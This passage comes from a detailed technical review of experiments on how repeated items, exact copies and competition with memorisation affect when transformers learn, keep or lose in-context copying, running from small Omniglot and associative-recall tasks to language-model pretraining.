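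On ImageNet with only 15 classes, where memorising should be very easy, the journal article tests copies and label swapping separately and together. Burstiness alone produced no in-context learning, and swapping labels in 10% of sequences produced a little. Copies without swapping worked better, and adding swapping improved the result further. Easier matching and harder memorising therefore both contributed. Combining copies and swapping also slowed memorising, which is consistent with Reddy's view that each strategy affects how fast the network learns the other.

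The strongest evidence that easier matching isn't always enough comes from experiments with pretrained image encoders. When Bratulić and colleagues used encoders already trained on other images, the networks quickly memorised the labels and did not learn from the context. A pretrained encoder should place similar images close together, so it should have helped if matching were the only obstacle. Singh and colleagues' networks did learn from the context through a pretrained encoder, but their labels changed in every sequence, so memorising them was useless. Pretrained features therefore don't prevent a network from learning to match, but they probably let it memorise the labels first. A better encoder makes both matching and memorising easier, whereas an exact copy makes only matching easier.

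## Results on which the three explanations disagree

All three explanations predict that repetition within a context favours in-context learning, so that result can't decide between them. Reddy's competition explanation concerns which method a network learns first. The other two concern how long copying takes to learn. The sparse-attention explanation is that extra copies give attention an easier target, and the exact-copies explanation is that identical items are easier to match. All three can be partly right, but some results contradict each of them as a complete account.

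### Number of classes

In associative recall, doubling the number of possible tokens made the plateau about 1.7 times as long. In the 2022 Omniglot experiments, where networks could memorise the labels, more classes led to stronger in-context learning. The sparse attention explanation fits the first result but does not explain the second, because a longer plateau should make in-context learning less likely. The exact copies explanation does not explain the second result either, because more classes give the network more items to tell apart, and Singh and colleagues found that this slowed the matching step. The competition explanation can account for the second result if extra classes slow memorising more than they slow copying.

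Nguyen and Reddy measured both speeds. Their dataset had K random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. The context usually contained 100 of these vectors, and the query was an exact copy of one. Each item shared a token with its label, so the network needed only one attention layer and no previous-token head. The network memorised the labels when K was well below 10,000 and copied from the context when K was well above that.

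A shortage of memory would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, they trained the memorising part of the network separately on datasets of 500 to 50,000 items. It had enough capacity for all of them, but the time it needed grew roughly as K^0.7. The time needed to learn copying depends on the context length N and not on K. Setting the two times equal gives the number of items at which the network should switch from memorising to copying:

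K\* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

Nguyen and Reddy trained full networks with different context lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41. Reddy's earlier paper did not include a test like this.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, changed the speeds directly. In their data, each sequence moves between ten states according to one of K fixed sets of transition probabilities. A network can either memorise the K sets and use the sequence to work out which one applies, or use an induction head to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. The induction head appeared only when K was above about 94. Above that, the time it took to appear did not depend on K, so greater variety did not help by making the head form faster.

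They then weakened the gradient for previous-token attention without changing what the network computes from a given input, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they gave a later layer a signal showing which set of probabilities was in use. This sped up memorising, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first experiment is the cleaner test because it alters only the speed of learning, while the second also gives the network information it would otherwise have to extract from the sequence.

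Both studies support the competition explanation more directly than the Omniglot results do, but neither varied repetition. Nguyen and Reddy's contexts nearly always had one copy of the query, and in Gibson and colleagues' sequences every state recurred many times. Their results show that learning speed can determine whether a network memorises, but not how much repetition changes that speed.

Competition also doesn't explain why a larger vocabulary slowed associative recall. One likely reason is that Zucchet and colleagues gave each possible token its own input dimension, and in their theory more input dimensions lengthen the plateau. Nguyen and Reddy kept their vectors at 63 dimensions as K increased, and the Omniglot image encoder always produced 64-dimensional vectors. This explanation is an inference, and the slower matching in Singh and colleagues' networks suggests that dimension isn't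 the only factor.

Bryan Chan and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the 2022 experiments, trained networks on a mixture of five common classes and a varying number of rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning was harder to start but slower to fade. A longer plateau would produce the harder start, while the slower fading fits the competition explanation because the network had more to memorise.

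### Tasks with nothing to memorise

The values in associative recall change with every sequence, so a network has no fixed pairs to memorise. Repetition still made the ability to recall values appear up to about four times sooner. Competition can't have caused this speed-up because there was no competing solution. The exact-copies explanation doesn't account for it either. A key is the same token every time it occurs, so one occurrence already provides an exact match, yet further copies helped.

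Nguyen and Reddy also prevented memorising by replacing the entire dataset at every training step. Their networks still learned to copy, after a median time proportional to the context length. In associative recall, the time grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. This difference supports Zucchet and colleagues' suggestion that the high exponent comes from having to learn two attention patterns together, since Nguyen and Reddy's task needs only one.

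Nguyen and Reddy's equations show how competition and sparse attention fit together. In a simplified version of their network, β is how strongly the query attends to its copy, and w is how strongly the output follows the label found there. Early in training,

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(exp(β) − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w exp(β)

The factor c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part assigns to the wrong label. It is 1/2 while that part performs at chance and approaches zero as memorisation proceeds. The other factor, c₂, lies between 0 and 1 and has little effect while w is small.

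If c₁ is constant and the c₂ term is omitted, these equations match those for the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' simplified layer, with c₁/N in place of 1/(T√d). With c₁ at 1/2, copying takes about N√(2π) units of time, or about 250 for a context of 100 items. The sparse-attention explanation concerns the factor 1/N, the share of attention the copy receives at first. The competition explanation concerns c₁, which multiplies the growth rates of both w and β. If the network finishes memorising before it learns to copy, c₁ falls to zero and both stop growing.

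Before the network learns to copy, memorisation affects how copying develops, but copying contributes so little to the output that it hardly affects how fast the network memorises. Reddy's argument that each method slows the other therefore applies to copying's effect on memorisation only once the network can copy.

The associative recall experiments did not establish that faster copying leads to a preference for copying. Gibson and colleagues' first intervention provides much of the missing evidence. Slowing only the induction head made networks memorise at values of K where they would otherwise have used the context. Repetition should have the opposite effect if it speeds up the induction head, but Gibson and colleagues did not test this.

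### Variation within classes

The 2022 and 2025 experiments seem to contradict each other. In 2022, in-context learning was weakest when each class consisted of a single unchanging image. In 2025, Bratulić and colleagues got their best results when the context contained exact copies of the query. But in the 2022 single-image condition, the context also contained exact copies of the query, because every example of the query's class was the same image. The ease of matching the query to a copy therefore can't by itself explain why the results differ.

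The likely explanation is that the two changes affect memorising differently. Using one image per class removes variation from the whole dataset, so with 1,600 classes the network has 1,600 images to memorise instead of the 32,000 it would have with 20 drawings per class. This also makes matching easier, but it apparently helps memorising more. Placing a copy of the query in the context changes only the images in that sequence. The network is still trained on many drawings of each character, so memorising stays about as hard as before while matching becomes easier.

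This is an inference, since neither group tested the two changes against each other, but there is separate evidence for each half of it. For the half about matching, Bratulić and colleagues found that one exact copy led to in-context learning, while one different drawing did not.

The best evidence for the half about memorising comes from Bryan Chan and colleagues. They represented each class as a vector of length 1 in 64 dimensions and added random noise to create its members. In the main experiments, the context held only one labelled example, which belonged to the query's class 90% of the time, so a network could be right that often by copying the label without comparing anything. Noise therefore made the classes harder to memorise but did little to hinder copying.

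With little or no noise, the networks relied on memorised labels. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in each dimension, they learned from the context but lost this ability with larger training sets. At 0.4, they kept it even with the largest training sets, which had about a million examples. At that noise level, two members of the same class have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.09, which helps explain why memorising worked poorly. More variation within classes can evidently favour in-context learning just by making memorising harder.

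Competition can explain the 2025 result only if easier matching also contributed, because memorising was about as difficult with the copies as without them. In the 2022 result, in-context learning was weakest in the condition where matching was easiest, so exact copies can't explain that result without competition.

### One copy or several

Under the sparse-attention explanation, each additional copy should shorten the plateau, whereas under the exact-copy explanation, one copy may be enough. Bratulić and colleagues' Omniglot results partly support both, since one copy was enough but three worked best.

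Bryan Chan and colleagues varied how many of the four labelled items in each context belonged to the query's class, from one to four. More relevant items produced stronger in-context learning, and with too few the networks did not learn from the context at all. But more relevant items also made guessing more accurate. A network that copies a random label from the context is right 25% of the time with one relevant item, 50% with two, 75% with three and always with four. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the network having less need to match the query to the right item.

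Their theory gives another reason to expect the number of relevant examples to matter. In one case they analyse, attention can favour a relevant item over an irrelevant one by a factor of at most 7.4. With one relevant item among eight, the loss from copying can't fall below about 0.5, because the irrelevant labels still receive nearly half of the attention. With three relevant items, the limit is about 0.2. Extra relevant examples therefore make copying more accurate in the end, as well as faster to learn. A transformer can sharpen its attention much further when the match is exact, so this benefit should matter most for items that are hard to match. That might be why one exact copy was enough on Omniglot but one different drawing of the same character was not.

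In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues varied B in a task that requires more than copying. The task has three sets of labels for the same 64 classes, and each context contains four item-label pairs from one set. In most runs the context does not contain the query's class, so the network must memorise the labels in all three sets and use the context to tell which set applies. Accuracy first levels off at 30–40%, because a network that ignores the context has to guess which of the three sets is in use. It then rises to about 75% when the network uses information about which labels are present, and to 100% when it uses the item-label pairs.

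When a quarter of the sequences were bursty, networks tended to skip the first of these stages, the memorising phase, as B increased. Raising the bursty fraction while keeping B at 1 instead merged the separate stages into a smoother rise.

Both competition and sparse attention predict the effect of raising B, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The first stage also disappeared in runs without any bursty sequences when Minegishi and colleagues greatly increased the variation within classes, which they attribute to slower memorising. Its disappearance could therefore mean that the network learned to use the context faster or that it memorised more slowly. The result also concerns the order of learning, not the final preference, because three quarters of the sequences still required memorised labels. At B = 4, the highest possible value with four pairs, every label in a bursty context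 is correct, so the network can answer without matching items.

Nguyen and Reddy's equations suggest how the effects of the number of copies and competition combine, though they did not test this case. With B copies in a long context, the initial share of attention would be B/N instead of 1/N, so copying should appear about B times sooner. Since the time to memorise grows as K^0.7, the threshold K\* should fall by a factor of B^1.43. With four copies, a network could then learn copying with about a seventh as many items.

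It also implies that another copy should always shorten the time to learn copying, but changes the final method only if copying would otherwise have come too late. Near the threshold, whether it does can depend on the network's random starting weights, because the time to learn copying is proportional to exp(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. In about 250 runs close to the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy found that nearly all networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

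### An experiment to separate the explanations

Bratulić and colleagues varied the number of examples and whether they were exact copies, mostly with fixed labels. Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of copies in a task where the labels, in effect, changed every time. A more informative experiment would combine three factors on Omniglot while keeping the number of classes constant:

- one, two or four examples of the query's class in each context
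- exact copies of the query or different drawings of the same character
- labels that stay fixed throughout training or change in every sequence

This gives 12 conditions. Each should use all the drawings, so that memorising is equally hard whenever the labels are fixed. The context should be long, perhaps 32 pairs, so that four copies take up only a small part of it. Another class should appear as often as the query's class, as in the 2022 design.

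The mix of labels also needs to be the same across conditions. When Nguyen and Reddy required every context to have equal numbers of the two labels, far fewer of their networks learned to copy, even though the context still contained a copy of the query. The test should be the same for all networks, with new characters and a context that includes one drawing of the query's class that differs from the query. Each condition would need dozens of runs because results near the threshold are all-or-nothing.

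The conditions with changing labels would measure how fast networks learn to copy when memorising is useless. Those with fixed labels would show which method they adopt when both work. Taken alone, the explanations predict:

| Comparison | Competition | Sparse attention | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples, changing labels | No prediction | Shorter plateau, by a similar factor for copies and different drawings | Little gain beyond the first exact copy |
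| Exact copy instead of a different drawing, changing labels | No prediction | Little change if the number of examples is the same | Much shorter plateau |
| Fixed labels instead of changing ones | Networks copy only if they learn it before they finish memorising | No reason for networks to memorise instead | No reason for networks to memorise instead |

The competition explanation makes no prediction in the first two rows because it takes as given how quickly networks learn to copy. But it makes a precise prediction about the two halves of the experiment together. Suppose that, with changing labels, networks trained on one exact copy and networks trained on four different drawings learn to copy equally quickly. With fixed labels, the same share of runs in each group should then end up copying, because memorising is equally hard for both. If the shares differ, the type of repetition affects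 the outcome in some way other than through how quickly networks learn to copy.

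## Whether repeated data teach general copying or a shortcut, and whether it lasts

A network can learn to answer correctly on repeated data without learning to match the query to anything. Consider a sequence in which one pair appears twice:

fox 7, owl 3, fox 7, hen 5, fox ?

The network can find an earlier "fox" and copy the number beside it, or it can ignore the animals and give the most common number. Both methods give 7. In "fox 7, owl 3, hen 5, cat 2, fox ?", copying still gives 7, but each number appears only once, so no number is the most common and a guess among the four is right a quarter of the time.

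Chan and colleagues repeated a second class as often as the query's class, so that a model couldn't reliably answer by choosing the most frequent label in the context. Not every experiment includes this control, and it doesn't prevent every shortcut.

### Too much repetition

In associative recall experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, more repetition always made the training loss fall sooner, but networks trained with heavy repetition did badly on contexts without it. Zucchet and colleagues point out that choosing the most frequent value works whenever the query's key appears at least twice. Reliance on this shortcut would explain the poor results, though accuracy alone can't show that the networks used it.

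Some networks trained with a lot of repetition began to improve on the unrepeated test late in training. This resembles "grokking", in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has mastered its training data. The likely reason is that B was only an average, so a few training contexts still contained the query's key just once. Suppose these make up 5% of the data and each has 32 pairs. A network that counts perfectly but has to guess on these contexts has an average loss of about

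0.05 × ln 32 ≈ 0.17

Only matching can remove this loss, so training continues to favour it slightly.

Too much cross-sample repetition also hurt, probably because a network could do fairly well by learning to look up only the two favoured keys.

All of this is consistent with the theory that repetition shortens the plateau, because that theory predicts how fast the training loss falls, not how well the network will do on other data. A quick fall in the training loss is therefore poor evidence of general copying, and researchers also need to test on contexts without repetition.

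### Related examples and indiscriminate copying

If every example in the context is related to the query, training does little to teach a network which one to use. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in large language models. They fine-tuned (further trained) four open models with roughly one to eight billion parameters on a particular task. Each training prompt contained up to five solved examples followed by a new input.

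The main task was translation from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi or German. With a general and a specialist test set for each language, this gave 32 combinations of model, language and test set. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the examples for training:

- no examples, as in ordinary fine-tuning
- random examples
- the examples most similar to the new input
- a mixture that they call contrastive

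Some prompts in the mixture had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had several random examples and one that was usually related. The researchers also added a near-copy of the new input, a paraphrase with the correct answer, to a fraction of the prompts.

They then tested the models on prompts with five examples and sorted the results by how similar the closest example was to the input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with random examples were about equally accurate at every level of similarity. When the closest example scored above 0.67, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without examples, which did worse than the original models. So training with random examples didn't preserve the models' existing ability to use a relevant one.

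Models trained with similar examples had the opposite problem. They used close examples well but were usually the least accurate of the fine-tuned models when the closest example scored below 0.33. The mixture was competitive across the whole range. The results were broadly the same for translating requests into formal commands and writing database queries, except that training with similar examples caused no weakness at low similarity on the database task. That task had so few examples to choose from that the "similar" ones were often nearly random.

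To test for indiscriminate copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the input in the context, then shuffled the answers so that every example had a wrong answer. A model that matches inputs should give the answer next to the paraphrase. The copying score measures how closely the output resembles any of the other answers. Models trained on similar examples scored higher than the other models.

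This score is hard to interpret because one of the other answers is the correct translation, paired with an unrelated sentence. A model could reproduce it by recognising the right translation rather than by copying blindly. But the models trained on similar examples seemed to have learned less of the task in their weights, so greater knowledge probably doesn't explain their higher scores. Malu and colleagues treat the measure as a stress test because answers wouldn't be shuffled in normal use.

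They conclude that a model needs contrast between related and unrelated examples, including within a single context, to learn to use examples selectively. The reasoning is sound and also applies to counting, since copying any label works when all of them are right. The experiments support the mixture more clearly than they support contrast within each context. Without the paraphrases, accuracy fell when a very close example was available. Without the real similar examples, accuracy fell at medium similarity, but that change removed both the all-similar prompts and the mixed ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of contrast within a context.

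These models could already learn from context before fine-tuning, so the study is more informative about how further training preserves or damages this ability than about how it first develops.

### In-context learning can fade

A network that has learned to match new items may later lose that ability. Singh and colleagues showed this in 2023 in training runs of up to 50 million steps. They used 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each and made every sequence bursty, so copying was enough to solve the whole training task.

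In both runs, in-context accuracy peaked after the point where Chan and colleagues had stopped training, then gradually declined until the ability was gone. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose, so the decline could not be detected from the loss alone.

Even a network that memorised very slowly had plenty of opportunity to learn the drawings' labels, because there were only 32,000 drawings and each one was the query about 50,000 times. The network wasn't memorising whole sequences, since at 32 sequences per step it saw at most 1.6 billion of the roughly 10^27 possible ones.

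Singh and colleagues saw the same decline in networks of different depths and in those trained on word vectors. Two other groups have since reproduced it in other settings, according to *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, the 2025 follow-up by many of the same researchers.

### The strategy that takes over

The follow-up examined what replaces in-context learning. Its main network had two attention layers, with eight heads each, and no feedforward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately). Each training sequence contained two labelled images and a query from one of the two classes. The 12,800 classes had fixed labels.

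Suppose X is always 24 in training and Y is always 25. The researchers used three tests to identify the network's strategy:

| Context | Query | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 means the network follows the context, 24 means it follows the stored label |
| Z 24, Y 25 | X | 24 means it can use a stored label that is present in the context |
| Z 31, Y 25 | X | 24 means it can produce a stored label without seeing it |

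The network first answered 25 on the swapped-label test in the top row, as expected if it was learning from the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, both strategies were present and the balance gradually shifted. By the end, the network answered 24. It was also 98.7% accurate on the second test, where the researchers counted only the two labels in the context. On the third test, its accuracy was 0.08%, against a chance level of 0.008%.

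So the network had memorised each character's label, but could use it only when that label appeared in the context. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It relies on memorised labels, so it doesn't work for new characters and isn't general copying.

The two strategies use mostly the same mechanism. During in-context learning, the two layers form an ordinary induction head. Later, the first-layer heads attend to each label itself instead of the image before it. The researchers suspect that these heads convert each label into something like a typical image of its class, though they couldn't verify this directly. The second layer could then still match these representations to the query and copy the corresponding label.

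To test whether the second layer stayed the same, the researchers combined parts of the network from different points in training. When they gave earlier versions the final second layer, all but those from the very start of training behaved much as before. When they instead fixed the first layer at some point, the network's behaviour hardly changed after that point, so the switch happens in the first layer.

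### Competition and cooperation

Because the strategies share a second layer, learning one can help with the other. The researchers trained the same kind of network on labels that changed in every sequence, so that only in-context learning would work, and its progress stalled on a long plateau. When they gave a new network the second layer from one that had finished training on fixed labels, it learned quickly.

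That second layer came from a network that had once learned in context, which might explain why it helped. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a network trained only on sequences where the right label appeared beside the wrong image, so in-context learning couldn't solve the task. These layers still helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Later ones had presumably become too specialised.

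This complicates the idea that copying and memorising simply compete, because this network learned to copy more easily when fixed labels made another strategy possible. How fast a network learns with changing labels therefore does not always predict how fast it would learn to copy with fixed ones.

Competition between in-context learning and the later strategy still matters. Once the later strategy had fully formed, switching the network to ordinary bursty data produced no in-context learning, as expected from Reddy's argument about learning order. The later strategy can also form without in-context learning. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the later strategy developed on much the same schedule.

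They summarise these interactions as "coopetition", a term for rivals that also cooperate, and reproduce them in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is

loss = (E₁ + δ) × E₂ + penalty

E₁ is the remaining error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the remaining error of the later strategy. Both depend on the same second-layer parts. The penalty is large when the first layer strongly supports both strategies at once, and δ is a small disadvantage that in-context learning has even when fully learned.

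In-context learning comes first because its first-layer part has 20 numbers to learn, compared with 160 for the later strategy. When E₁ reaches zero, the first term is still δ × E₂. Training can remove this only by improving the later strategy, and the penalty then eliminates in-context learning. If δ is zero, the loss can reach zero while E₂ is still large, so in-context learning, which is learned faster, persists.

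The model reproduces the order of events but assumes the disadvantage δ without explaining it. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that the softness of attention might cause it. A head always gives some weight to the wrong labels, so an answer copied from the context keeps a small error. The follow-up adds that in-context learning must match the query to a different drawing each time, whereas a character's label never changes.

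### Do always-bursty data create the later strategy?

When every sequence is bursty, the right label is always in the context, so the two-layer network only has to choose between two labels. This is much easier to do from memory than choosing among all 12,800. If a network's stored associations favoured the right label over a random wrong one 98.7% of the time, it would do well on the training sequences. But about 170 of the 12,799 wrong labels would still outrank the right one, so the network would almost always fail if it had to choose from the full set.

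The later strategy seems to depend on the guarantee that the right label is in the context, not on the repeated image. It also formed when the context contained that label but no image of the query's class.

If some sequences lack the right label, training rewards the network for memorising labels well enough to produce them unaided. Chan and colleagues' networks scored much higher on the standard in-weights test when only part of the data was bursty, and their in-context learning also began to fade earlier. Always-bursty data therefore seem to delay the fading and do not cause it. They also allow a network to replace in-context learning with a strategy that still relies on the labels in the context.

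Bursty sequences don't guarantee that a network will learn to rely on context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reports some ordinary memorising with 1,600 classes of only five drawings each, even though every sequence was bursty, and considerably more when the network had feedforward layers. If the labels are easy enough to memorise, a network can learn to produce them without using the context.

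### Exact copies and persistence

If in-context learning fades because different drawings are hard to match, exact copies should help it last. An experiment with the two-layer network tested this by making the relevant image in each context identical to the query. The data still included all 20 drawings of each character, so the labels were no easier to memorise. In-context learning persisted, and the network ended up following the context every time on the swapped-label test.

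They also tried exact copies in the 12-layer network from 2023 and saw no sign of a decline. This is weaker evidence, because larger networks lose the ability more slowly and the comparison network without copies had only partly lost it by the end of the run.

The results in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* are more mixed. Exact copies reduced the fading in Bratulić and colleagues' 12-layer network. Their three-layer network, with one head per layer, also learned well from copies at first, but lost the ability as it memorised more. Its attention patterns came to resemble those of the network trained without copies.

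The difference between the two small networks probably comes from the training data. Every sequence in the two-layer experiment had a relevant example, but 10% of Bratulić and colleagues' sequences had none. The network can't answer these by copying, so training keeps pushing it to memorise, as in Reddy's experiments with partly bursty data. Other differences between the networks could also have contributed. Training the three-layer network on always-bursty data with copies would show how much the missing examples matter.

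The slower fading in Bratulić and colleagues' runs also doesn't establish that in-context learning would last in the 12-layer network, because the runs were short. They trained for at most 2 million steps with 16 sequences each, or 32 million sequences in total, while Singh and colleagues' longest runs used 50 times as many.

In the experiments on brain recordings, exact copies in the training data improved matching between different people's recordings, though mostly by a small amount. This suggests that copies can teach a network more than how to recognise identical items.

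### Other ways to preserve in-context learning

Singh and colleagues tested several other changes to the data and the network in 2023:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More classes | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings per class, from 10 to 20 | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | Never appears |
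| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Larger vectors at each position | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | No decline during the runs |
| Strong L2 regularisation | Decline returns |

L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights. It was the most effective remedy in these experiments. With moderate regularisation, in-context learning persisted and in-weights learning faded instead. Singh and colleagues infer that copying needs smaller weights overall than memorising. This is plausible because one matching procedure works for every class, while memorising requires a separate association for each.

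When the coefficient on the regularisation penalty was above 0.0001, in-context learning became temporary again, and the network didn't memorise the labels either.

The researchers also applied the penalty to one part of the network at a time. Applying it to the attention layers didn't prevent the decline, but applying it to the feedforward layers or the image encoder made the decline smaller. Earlier work had found that language models store facts in their feedforward layers, so Singh and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that memorising was displacing in-context learning. Feedforward layers can't be the only cause, though, since the two-layer network in the later study had none and still lost the ability.

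Larger vectors probably slow the decline by reducing the two strategies' competition for room, not by improving copying. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on tasks that only one strategy could solve, larger vectors consistently improved memorising but not in-context learning.

Most of these remedies only delay the decline, and regularisation preserves in-context learning but weakens memorising. Singh and colleagues found that the only effective way to get both in one network was to stop training at the right time. This requires testing in-context learning throughout training, because the decline does not show in the loss. It may also be hard to tell when the ability has gone permanently, since in one later experiment a two-layer network with feedforward layers lost in-context learning and then regained it.

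## Whether repetition has the same effect in language-model pretraining

In most of the small tasks so far, a network that finds the match for the query can get the right answer by copying the label or value beside it. In ordinary text, copying from a match does not always give the right answer, and a model can predict many tokens from grammar and common phrases.

Aoyama and colleagues studied induction heads in language models trained on web text and on artificial text with controlled repetition. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, added repeated sentences to the training text of somewhat larger models. Both groups measured copying and retrieval from the context but did not test few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a few worked examples. Their results therefore cover only part of what people usually mean by in-context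 learning in language models.

### How often pairs recur in training text

Aoyama and colleagues define frequency and reliability exactly. Frequency is the share of tokens in a context that have already occurred there. Reliability is the share of those recurring tokens whose next token also followed them earlier. Take their example:

A B C D E F A B E F

The last four of the ten tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10. Two of these four are followed by the same token as the first time (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 2/4. The other two don't count because the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. Multiplying frequency by reliability gives 0.2, the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair.

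In the Omniglot experiments, a character kept the same label throughout a sequence, so the reliability of a repeated class was effectively 1. It is much lower in real text. These are averages for four large collections of training text, split into tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary:

| Collection | Frequency, 64-token context | Reliability, 64-token context | Frequency, 1,024-token context | Reliability, 1,024-token context |
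|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 17% | 7% | 46% | 14% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 21% | 16% | 53% | 29% |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 22% | 14% | 55% | 30% |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 34% | 35% | 67% | 54% |

In contexts of 1,024 tokens, roughly 6% of the tokens in CC-100 complete a repeated pair, compared with about 36% in the Pile. These figures overstate how reliable copying is, because they count a successor that followed any earlier occurrence of the token. A word like "the" may have had 30 different successors by the end of a long context, and an attention head that copies one of them will usually choose the wrong one.

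Lindqvist and Orvieto counted repeated pairs in 2,048-token stretches with the same vocabulary. These pairs made up about 20% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and 44% in a large part of the Pile. Counting only rare pairs, those with at most 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens, lowered the shares to 2.4% and 4.3%. Most repeated pairs are therefore fairly common ones, such as "of the", which a model can learn to predict without looking back, so copying clearly helps in only a small part of the text.

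The amount of repetition in a model's input also depends partly on the tokeniser's vocabulary size. A tokeniser with fewer entries breaks more words into pieces, and the pieces of a repeated name recur in the same order. In 1,024-token stretches of CC-100, reliability is 17% with the T5 tokeniser, which has about 32,000 entries, and 12% with the Llama 3 tokeniser, which has about 128,000.

*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* suggests that language models learn from context so readily because text is full of exact copies of earlier tokens, which are easy to match. Around half the tokens in a long context are such copies, which supports the premise. But a match helps predict the next token only if that token also followed an earlier copy, and in CC-100 it did not about six times in seven.

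### Training on text with more or less repetition

Adding or deleting pairs would break the grammar of real text, so Aoyama and colleagues varied the amount of repetition by choosing which text to train on. They cut CC-100 into chunks as long as the model's context and sorted them by whether any pair occurred twice. Then they trained models on mixtures in which 30%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the chunks contained a repeated pair. They probably used 64-token chunks, since they found plenty of both kinds at that length, while almost all 1,024-token chunks contain a repeated pair.

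Their main model was a two-layer GPT-2-style transformer with about 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. They tracked the prefix-matching score of its best head during training and fitted three straight segments to the curve, for the early flat stretch, the rise and the levelling off. The first bend shows when the induction head starts to form, and the slope of the second segment shows how fast it grows.

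No induction head formed at the 30% setting. Across the other seven settings, more repetition went with faster growth of the heads (rank correlation 0.93, p = 0.002) and stronger heads at the end of training. The correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64 (p = 0.12). Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition affects how fast the heads grow but not when they start to form.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is much better than for the second. A negative correlation means that heads tended to appear earlier when more chunks contained repeats, as expected from the small tasks. With seven settings, a rank correlation must have an absolute value of at least about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this experiment could easily miss a real effect. Aoyama and colleagues also seem to have trained only one model per setting.

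The timing was also measured coarsely. In other runs with 64-token contexts and 16 sequences per update, heads appeared after about 20 million tokens, when checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart. If the repetition runs used similar settings, a moderate change in onset could fall between two checkpoints and be missed.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of chunks with at least one repeated pair, whereas the plateau law concerns B, the number of copies in each context. A chunk with one repeat counted the same as a chunk with ten, so this share is closer to the bursty fraction than to B. Raising it from 40% to 100% multiplies the number of chunks that can reward copying by only 2.5. The experiment therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the plateau law.

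The failure at 30% is harder to explain by a longer plateau alone. Heads did not appear at clearly different times in the runs from 40% to 100%, so a further reduction should delay them modestly, not prevent them from forming within a billion tokens. Reddy's account of competition allows for such a threshold, because a model that first learns to predict most of the text from its weights may never learn to copy. But this is only one run, and passages without a single repeated pair probably also differ from other passages in subject and style.

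### Batch size and context length

The onset depended much more clearly on two training settings: the context length and the batch size, which is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights. Aoyama and colleagues fitted this formula to 35 models:

updates before onset = 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62)

(Their symbol for the batch size is B, which has nothing to do with the number of copies in a context.)

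For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, 16^0.37 is about 2.8 and 1,024^0.62 is about 73.5. Their product is about 205, so the formula gives an onset of 574,000/205, or about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the predicted onset comes after about 46 million tokens. In Aoyama and colleagues' three runs at this setting, the onset averaged about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens. This assumes that the values they list are base-10 logarithms, as they appear to be.

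The 35 models included six from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives only about 390 updates but 820 million tokens. Differences in batch size and context length may therefore explain much of the wide range of reported onsets. The number of parameters made no detectable difference.

Predicted and observed onsets have a correlation of 0.986 when measured in tokens. That figure is somewhat inflated, because converting updates to tokens multiplies both the predicted and observed values by the same batch size and context length. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In that test, the formula accounted for 77% to 93% of the variance, depending on which models Aoyama and colleagues left out.

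According to the formula, doubling the context length means the onset comes after about 35% fewer updates. In Zucchet and colleagues' associative recall task, by contrast, doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context has three effects in ordinary text: each update covers more tokens, each context contains more repeated pairs, and the right earlier token is harder to find. They think the first two outweigh the third in language models. The recall task mostly isolates the third, because a longer sequence adds distractors without adding queries.

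Under the formula, doubling the context length means the model needs fewer updates to reach the onset, but each update uses twice as many tokens. The onset therefore comes about 30% later when measured in tokens.

The speed-up may also have a limit. In further runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads may have started appearing later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that difficulty of retrieval is a plausible reason, but they don't know whether the reversal is systematic. No heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where over 95% of chunks had no repeated pair.

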